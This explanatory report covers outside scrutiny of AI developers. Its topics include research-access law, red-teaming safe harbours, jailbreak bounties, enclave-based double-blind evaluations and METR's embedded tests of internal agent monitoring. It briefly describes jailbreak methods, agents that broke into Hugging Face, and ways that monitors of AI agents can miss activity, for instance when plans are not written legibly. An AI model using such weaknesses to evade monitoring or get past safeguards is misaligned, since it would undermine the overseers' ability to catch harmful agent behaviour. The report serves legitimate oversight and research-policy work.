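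Article 40 gives outside researchers a firmer claim to access than an invitation does, but only to data. The feed experiments also required Meta to alter the feeds of tens of thousands of people for months, and the article does not oblige platforms to do this for outsiders. Researchers can ask for the results of tests that a company has already run on its users, but they have no say in which tests it runs. Wagner also wanted legal protection for company researchers who speak openly about internal workings, which the article does not address.

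Enforcement began with an easier obligation in the same article, to let researchers collect public data without full vetting. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms that resist sharing public data are unlikely to hand over internal records without argument.

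### What AI developers have to open

No law like Article 40 gives academics a general right to data from the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The nearest substitutes, a European code of practice and an Illinois law, call for outside scrutiny but let the developer choose who does it.

| | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that sign it, for their most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
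| What outsiders examine | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Whether the company complies with the law and with its own safety framework |
| What the developer has to open | The model, to qualified evaluators | Evidence of compliance, to an auditor it hires |
| What it can keep closed | Weights, training data and code, unless a particular evaluation needs them | The model and its data, to everyone except the auditor |

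The European code, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk before release. A company can skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

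Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written chains of thought. This is deeper access than ordinary customers get. For pre-release tests, the code lists activations and gradients as examples of what evaluators may need. But because the code requires only "appropriate" access, a company that doesn't want to show its model's internals can say they aren't needed for a test.

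Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) compares this to the audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of large platforms. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Companies must then publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

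The law requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors check whether companies meet their own standards, which is a narrower task than the word "safety" in the law's title suggests. A company could pass by promising weak tests and carrying them out faithfully. A more ambitious framework would create more ways to fail, which gives developers some reason to promise less.

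Even so, the audit can check claims that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. If a framework says that staff test every model for dangerous abilities before release, an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether they did. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence. Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the state's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company subject to the audit, those amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

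## Testing released models without the developer's permission

Researchers can test a released model through an ordinary account, without an invitation from the company or a legal right to its data. They have found many weaknesses this way. In 2023, for example, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages that are rare in training data, and Qi and colleagues showed that customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its safety training without meaning to.

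Developers' terms of service often forbid testing released models without permission. A researcher who asks a chatbot for malware to see whether it refuses breaks the same rule as someone who wants the malware. The company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

### What happens to researchers who break the terms

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts.

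The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, investigated whether Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. The company also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney added a warning to its terms that it would "come find" users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money.

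The paper reports that fear of a ban also affects which risks people study. Some researchers try milder attacks on text models instead of testing for offensive images or testing models that use tools. Others share a discovery only with close contacts because they don't know whether they may publish it.

This evidence shows that bans happen, but not how often. The paper omits most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity, and its account of the wider effects comes from informal conversations with colleagues. It acknowledges that these accounts came only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, not from those who had been scared off. It also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Its examples of legal threats come mostly from ordinary computer security, though OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested ChatGPT for its copyright lawsuit.

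The review of seven companies' policies is firmer evidence, because the policies are public. No company fully protected independent safety research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their rules, and the review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

### Why researcher access programmes fall short

Some developers run programmes that researchers can apply to join. Depending on the programme, they may get free credits for queries, early use of a model or deeper access to a released one. Some companies also sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so outsiders can study how it affects safety training without joining a programme.

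Longpre and colleagues welcome these programmes but consider them a poor substitute for independent access. The company chooses the participants and can favour people who share its views. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Some applicants never heard back, so they did not know whether to wait, apply elsewhere or risk breaking the terms.

A programme may also give researchers little opportunity to pursue their own questions. OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it commissions the work and decides who does it, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate OpenAI programme with work on safety and misuse.

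### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to independent researchers, who would accept duties in return. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Both would cover tests for any flaw, including attempts to produce content that a company's usage policy forbids.

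| Part of the proposal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | The company does not sue over good-faith research, waives the terms that would forbid it, and speaks up for the researcher if someone else sues |
| Technical safe harbour | The company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers independent review of applications and appeals after a ban, and restores accounts it closed wrongly |
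| Researchers' duties | They report flaws promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), respect privacy and avoid disrupting the service |

A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, report the problem and delete all copies.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether research was in good faith. A researcher who embarrassed the company would have to rely on it to judge their work fairly. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard of good faith that researchers could use to defend themselves in court.

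A company that offers researchers a legal safe harbour can give up only its own right to sue. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution for it.

An open letter supporting the proposal drew more than 350 signatures from AI researchers and advocates. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. Cohere, another developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Yet in July 2023 many leading developers had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find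 and report flaws.

### How the law treats security research

The proposal borrows from computer security, where researchers spent years winning protection from legal action under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies can sue under both laws, and some violations are crimes.

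| | Security flaw in ordinary software | Harmful behaviour by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A bug that opens other customers' accounts | A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon |
| Criminal charges for hacking | Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers | The policy may not apply |
| Copyright law | Researchers won an exemption from Section 1201 | Researchers have asked for an exemption |
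| Companies' promises | Many offer a legal safe harbour | Few do, and the scope is often unclear |
| Publication | Researchers usually publish after giving the company time to fix the flaw | No settled custom |

AI safety research falls outside these protections largely because of how they define a flaw. The Justice Department's policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give racist advice may have used a valid account as any customer would. The advice is a fault in the product, but not clearly a security flaw.

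Official protection has changed little since 2024. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported a copyright exemption for AI safety research, but at the start of 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), was still citing the exemption as a recommendation. HackerOne had also asked the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

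Klyman and colleagues point out that even an exemption from the copyright law would leave researchers at legal risk under the anti-hacking law. They also note that a safe harbour in a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would cover research on social media but probably not on AI services.

### What developers offered in 2026

With no new guidance from the government, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. It covers tests of model behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them.

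Under the standard, the researcher and the company should try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, so that the company doesn't decide alone. If they can't agree, they should look to accepted practice. The company cannot withdraw protection because of a later disagreement.

But new HackerOne customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, while the older security safe harbour is on by default. Opting in does not expand the list of systems that researchers may test. HackerOne describes the AI version as protection from legal action, which is different from a promise to keep a researcher's account open.

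The large developers have mostly relied on their own programs. As late as August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic began testing one that month, and OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty on 25 March 2026. The table compares what the two companies offered in 2026.

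| Company | Open to anyone | Open only to accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for safety problems, including in products that act on a user's behalf; no payment for jailbreaks | Bounties for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons |
| Anthropic | A bounty for flaws in infrastructure and code; no payment for jailbreaks, though anyone can report one | A bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of prompts, that reveal dangerous biological information |

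The private schemes have advantages. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives participants free use of a model with the same safeguards as the company's most advanced one. OpenAI's public bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

In return, participants give up much of their freedom to publish. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's biological bounty both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say they took part, but they need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit.

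Keeping a jailbreak's method secret is reasonable when the jailbreak gives access to dangerous biological information, since a trick that no longer works on one model may still work on another. It is harder to justify a rule that lets the company stop a researcher from telling the public that a serious flaw existed and how long it lasted. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says the company fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

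That policy includes a legal safe harbour, but it excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks but does not extend this protection to the people who find them. In June 2026 the rules of its public bounty still gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

Other developers' terms are no more permissive. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included bypassing a model's safeguards. The paper concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can bypass safeguards, whether or not it counted as red teaming.

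They also found obstacles for researchers who want to use a model as a tool. OpenAI, for instance, required approval for national security work, but its terms had no direct link for requesting it. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow genuine research, including on sensitive subjects, under ethical oversight. They studied the written rules and did not interview researchers, so they could not tell how often companies enforce those rules.

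Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish explicit permission to test their models, set up channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Developers can do this without waiting for a law or an industry standard.

### Telling researchers from misusers

Developers have good reason to worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Automated monitors can have trouble telling a careful test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack from preparation for an attack. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to prevent a ban, criminals would do it too.

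Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway and the rules protect only good-faith work. This goes too far, because some people who would misuse a model are less capable than a foreign intelligence service, and a published jailbreak could help them. The original paper is more cautious and says that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more study.

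The paper also points out that a safe harbour protects conduct rather than people, so someone who breaks the rules by using a jailbreak to commit fraud can still be banned or sued. This approach works for lawsuits, because a court can look back at what happened. It works less well for very dangerous information, because a ban comes too late once somebody has the instructions for a weapon.

For accounts, Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest combining checks before and after the research:

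1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving their affiliation, the account they will use, a timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the account triggers an alarm, the company compares its activity with the registration. It can suspend an unregistered account as usual.
3. A researcher who is suspended despite registering can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

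Companies could also let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, so that developers would not have to vet thousands of applicants. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. This would be similar to the University of Michigan's control of the data from Meta's election study. It would do less to make research independent if companies accepted only a few friendly institutions.

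Registration has drawbacks too. One criterion in the plan is whether an account belongs to a recognised research institution, so an artist working alone, as Southen was, might not qualify. Registration also identifies the researcher's account to the developer, which could then treat it differently from customers' accounts, and the researcher would find this hard to detect.

Appeals may be the easiest part to introduce, and a recent case shows why they matter. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researcher had used the service to analyse the software on their own Samsung television. After 11 days and a public outcry, OpenAI restored the account, which had held about $500 in credit, and apologised for closing it by mistake.

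The researcher was using the model as a tool, not testing its safety, but the monitoring that caught them could also catch a safety researcher. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had never meant to ban such work and that the boundary was hard to define. A researcher with a smaller audience might have waited longer for an answer.

### What an ordinary account can reveal

Researchers with ordinary accounts can choose their own questions and publish without the developer's approval, if they accept the risk of a ban. They also test the product that customers use. Because there can be thousands of them, they can cover languages, cultures and professions that a company's own safety team may not.

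Like other black-box testers, researchers who work without the developer's permission can show that a model has a flaw but not that it has none. If a prompt reliably produces dangerous instructions, other people can try it, and the company can't easily deny the problem. But people with ordinary accounts can't test a model before its release or examine one that the company uses only internally.

A safe harbour would make this work less risky, but it would not give researchers a deeper view of the system or let them find out how many people a flaw affects. On social media, researchers can at least see public posts, but chatbot conversations are private. A researcher can show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice to someone who describes an eating disorder, but only the company's records could show how many people have received it.

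## Running researchers' code on data they cannot see

A chatbot company can't simply give outsiders its records of millions of private conversations, but it can run their analyses for them. A researcher writes a program that counts or compares things in the records, the company runs it on its own computers, and the researcher receives only the result.

OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, develops PySyft, free software for running researchers' code on data they cannot see. Beers and Toner (2025) describe two trials of it in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They conclude that AI companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing researchers access.

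### Dailymotion's recommendations

In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a joint effort against terrorist and violent extremist material online. One of its projects supported OpenMined's work on tools for studying recommendation algorithms. In 2023 four outside researchers used the tools at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video site.

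The work at Dailymotion went as follows:

1. Dailymotion loaded 10 million records of video recommendations onto a secure server. They included how often people had viewed a video, which algorithm had recommended it and a "suggestiveness" score, which the company calculated from signs of violence and sexual content.
2. The company gave the researchers mock data, with the same structure as the real records, so that they could write and test their code.
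3. The researchers proposed a question: did the algorithms favour more suggestive videos? They submitted their code and explained exactly how it would answer the question.
4. Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand and approved it.
5. The server ran the code on the real records and returned the results.

Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos from the whole range of scores, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. The main algorithm also gave 75% of its recommendations to 10% of the videos.

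The researchers learned these facts, which Dailymotion had not published, without seeing anyone's viewing history. But the main finding relies on the company's own score. If the score missed some kinds of violent video, the researchers could not easily have noticed, because they could not browse the records. The score also did not single out extremist material, which was the Christchurch Call's main concern.

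At LinkedIn, the same researchers analysed 70 million records of what the site had shown in users' feeds. Technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of American jobs. Wagh and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenMined, present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. The evidence is weak, because lawyers and programmers may post on LinkedIn more than builders do.

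### Adding noise to a count

Hiding the records does not fully protect the people in them, because a result can reveal private information about one person. Suppose a company publishes the number of users who have told its chatbot about an eating disorder. A snoop knows that 999 users have, and is unsure about only one other, a colleague. If the published number is 1,000, the snoop learns that the colleague has too.

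Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random error, called noise, to each answer. In a common version of the method, the chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is

P(|noise| > *t*) = e^(−ε*t*)

The owner of the data chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 0.5, the noise changes the count by more than 6 only about 5% of the time. The software might report 997, which is close enough for almost any research. The snoop learns very little from this, because a true count of 999 would produce 997 only about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as often as a true count of 1,000 would. A snoop who had thought the chances were even would now be 62% sure, wrongly, that the colleague was not in the count, and no single answer with this much noise could make that snoop any surer.

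If someone repeats the question, the noise averages out, and the mean of 400 such answers would usually be within 0.3 of the truth. The software therefore keeps a privacy budget and subtracts ε from it for every answer. A budget of 1 allows two answers at ε = 0.5 or ten at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.1 the noise can easily reach 30 in either direction. That hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it makes the answer useless for a harm that has affected 12 people, and AI safety researchers are often looking for rare harms.

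The data owner also sets the privacy budget, and a company could choose one too small for researchers to learn much. Differential privacy doesn't protect trade secrets either. It hides individuals' data but can still release accurate totals, which may be what a competitor wants to know.

Accounts of the 2023 trials differ on how much the companies used privacy budgets. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's case study published on a British government website, says that PySyft enforced a privacy budget on the researchers' queries. Wagh and colleagues say that LinkedIn used a privacy budget but Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand.

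### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Dailymotion had data to protect and the researchers did not. In a test of an AI model, both sides may have something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let *P* be what one party wants to keep private and *R* what it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

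*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs to run a model whose weights the owner guards. The owner may want to know what the evaluator is doing with the model, but the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in the training data. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

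Evaluators who use a company's API send it every question in readable form. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private one. The company can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether it kept that promise.

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested a technical solution using a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the company renting out the machine cannot read it. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Staff on both sides first saw made-up stand-ins for each other's material. A researcher wrote the evaluation code, and both organisations read and approved it. The enclave then received the model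 and the questions in encrypted form, ran the code, and returned the results only to the researcher who had started the test. Afterwards it shut down and erased what remained.

The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. The questions were five rows sampled from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset. Neither side had a real secret to protect, and the trial produced no information about the safety of Anthropic's models.

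The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who took part in the trial, reports that writing, approving and running the code took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent reaching agreement, even with everybody on the same call. Anthropic could see the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

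### How an enclave proves what it ran

The institute had to know that the enclave would run the approved code and not a version that copied its questions. The proof, called attestation, uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process:

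1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone can check a signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over to it.
3. The chip signs a report that lists all the hashes. The report also includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
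4. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can rebuild the software and work out the right hashes.
5. If every hash matches, the party sends its data through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.

Attestation proves which code ran, but someone still has to read the code to check whether it leaks data. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are closed and the manufacturer vouches for the signatures. A cloud company cannot fake an attestation report alone, but it could if it colluded with the manufacturer or got hold of a chip's secrets.

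Attackers have extracted data from earlier enclaves indirectly, for example by measuring how long operations take. Services built on enclaves can have other weaknesses too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then cut off three of them, apparently including one that runs its models only in enclaves. That alone doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware, but it is a reason not to assume a service is secure just because it uses enclaves.

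### The Gemini tests of 2026

The GPT-2 trial did not show whether a company would put a valuable model into an enclave. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had done so. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, whose weights are secret. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

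AVERI used prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmark organisation, had never run through any model. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to their own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

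This was a much better test than the one with GPT-2, because both sides had something to lose. OpenMined now says that the earlier trial missed the "central milestone" of protecting actual confidential assets. The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that the procedure works, but it gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how safely the model answered.

The protection was also weaker than the design can provide. The code that runs a model can be a trade secret, so PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code. The software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google would have had to rewrite the code that runs Gemini using only approved functions, and the team decided this was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not check all of the code.

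The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are meant to protect users from a dishonest cloud company, and here the cloud company was also the developer the evaluators were hiding their questions from. Google had little reason to cheat in a trial it wanted to succeed, but an auditor who suspects a developer of cheating would need someone else to verify the report.

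### Whether companies can still refuse

The three trials provide different amounts of support for Beers and Toner's claim.

| | Dailymotion, 2023 | Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code ran on | Real recommendation records | GPT-2 and five rows of public data | A secret model and unpublished prompts |
| What the researchers could not see | Individual records | Nothing that was really secret | The model's weights and some of the code |
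| What the company could not see | Nothing | Nothing that was really secret | The prompts and the answers |
| What the public learned | How three algorithms treated suggestive videos | How long the process took | That the process worked |

The claim is strongest when the concern is users' privacy. A company that refuses every question about its records because they contain personal data now has to explain why it can't return totals, as Dailymotion and LinkedIn did. Wagh and colleagues point out that Anthropic already produces such summaries for itself with Clio, a system that groups and counts topics in over a million conversations with its chatbot.

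Beers and Toner's claims about intellectual property went beyond their evidence in February 2025, when the only model anyone had tested this way was one that anyone could download. The Gemini tests have since supplied some of the missing evidence for evaluators who need only a model's answers. For researchers who want to study a model's internals, a company can still reasonably say that nobody has shown how to keep a secret architecture hidden from them.

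The word "conclusive" leaves room for good reasons in a particular case. OpenMined went further in its case study, writing that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to oversight. On the same page, OpenMined warns that PySyft was not yet ready for trials on private data without its help.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the result. Participants wrote the reports on the enclave trials. OpenMined lists Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Beers and Toner worked, among PySyft's early supporters, and thanks Toner by name.

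### The company's veto

Beers and Toner acknowledge the procedure's main weakness, which is that the owner could reject any question in every trial they describe. A company that can no longer refuse on the grounds that it can't show researchers the data can still refuse to approve a query. Dailymotion's staff knew what the researchers wanted to find out before the code ran, and could have turned down anything likely to embarrass the company.

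Code review also gives the owner a plausible excuse to reject code, since careless or malicious code could leak data. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that would make companies answer important questions. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for social media by letting a regulator decide whether researchers get access.

Mutual secrecy limits a company's power to block tests of its models. In the Gemini trials, Google had to agree to the evaluation but could not reject individual prompts, because it never saw them.

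### Whether customers get the same model

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. It may be tempted to, because the safest version may not be the one that customers like best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design. But an evaluator would still have to trust the company to give the right number.

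An enclave could also record a hash of the model's weights. This would prove which file the evaluators tested, but not which one customers use. Some providers have started to run models for customers in enclaves too, so that users can check the software before they send a prompt. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. If a company used enclaves for both purposes and recorded the weights each time, evaluators could compare the hashes.

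Without enclaves on the customers' side, evaluators might detect a switch by comparing the two versions' answers. Brundage and colleagues say that such fingerprinting methods may detect significant changes to a model's weights, but that researchers need to better understand their limits.

A company could also delete awkward entries from its records before a researcher's code ran, and the code would correctly count only what was left. Beers and Toner mention checks against deleted logs and swapped models only as possible future features.

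### Larger models and open-ended questions

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that confidential evaluation needed "significant efficiency improvements" before it would be viable for the most advanced models. Later that year, Trask and colleagues, including Brundage, wrote that computing was no longer the main obstacle. They put the slowdown from encryption at under 5% and said legal agreements and code review caused most of the delay.

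The 5% figure describes the protected hardware, and the Gemini tests needed only one processor. The largest models have trillions of parameters and run on many processors. Trask and colleagues say testing them will require clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections, which they have yet to build. Clusters also create new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between processors can reveal something about the model's design. The overhead of a test at that scale is therefore still unknown.

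Researchers who have to submit code for approval need to have a question first, and better hardware won't change that. If they could browse the dataset, they might notice a strange entry, follow it up and end up with a different question. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can query a training dataset that isn't public. Bucknall and colleagues note that such a query can establish whether a dataset contains a particular copyrighted text, but is probably not enough for a thorough search for harmful content, because the searcher would have to guess what to ask for.

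Mock data are a limited substitute for real data. At LinkedIn, the mock data followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had many extreme values. Code that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, and the researchers had to make a series of further requests to learn what the real data looked like. Wagh and colleagues, who report this, say that the queries would have been impossible without mock data, but that the mock data were sometimes misleading.

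Remote queries suit narrow questions that researchers ask repeatedly, such as whether a chatbot gives harmful advice more often this month than last. Working on site is better for investigations that change direction as they go, because researchers can look through documents and question staff, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI.

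## METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) became known for testing AI models from outside the companies that built them. In 2026 its staff also began working inside two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What tests before release miss

In most outside evaluations so far, the developer has let evaluators query a checkpoint, a saved copy of the nearly finished model, through an API shortly before release. The evaluators give it tasks and grade the results, often in a hurry. In 2025, for example, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Evaluators still do this work, and METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

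Before a model goes on sale, these tests can usefully show what it is able to do. But the developer's own staff start using it earlier. They may have it write code, run experiments or help train the next model, often as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can therefore be dangerous before the public gets it. If an agent attacks another company's computers during training, a test in the last weeks before release comes too late. A prototype that the developer never plans to release may not get an outside test at all.

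How much harm an agent can do also depends on which files and servers it can reach, whether other software monitors it, and whether anyone reads the alarms. Evaluators who send tasks through an API see none of this. If they test one copy of a model at a time, they also can't find out how thousands of copies behave side by side.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should work at developers' offices, with access comparable to that of the developers' own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The paper acknowledges that on-site evaluators take up employees' time and may accidentally see trade secrets or uncover something embarrassing or illegal, but considers these problems manageable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had already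 promised this kind of access when the paper appeared.

The table compares three of the engagements in 2026 in which METR went beyond testing a model before its release.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internal monitoring of AI agents | The agents that broke into Hugging Face | The company's own assessment of a risk |
| People | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research | Three from METR |
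| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits | A "relatively lightweight" review |
| Access | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with staff | The internal version of the assessment, and nothing else |

### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

A company that runs thousands of agents can't have a person watch each one. It relies on monitors, which are programs that read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious for staff to review. Monitoring can fail if it doesn't cover an important activity, doesn't recognise harmful behaviour, or if nobody follows up on a flag.

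In March 2026 a METR researcher tested part of Anthropic's system from the inside and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR does not think that the models of the time could easily have exploited them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that the researcher could plan in private, and that monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. This is reassuring as long as models write out their plans in a form that monitors can read and the monitors do read them.

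The exercise was small, since one person looked at only some of the systems. OpenAI later allowed a similar test. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new weaknesses. Since outsiders found problems at both companies, carelessness at one of them probably doesn't fully explain the problems.

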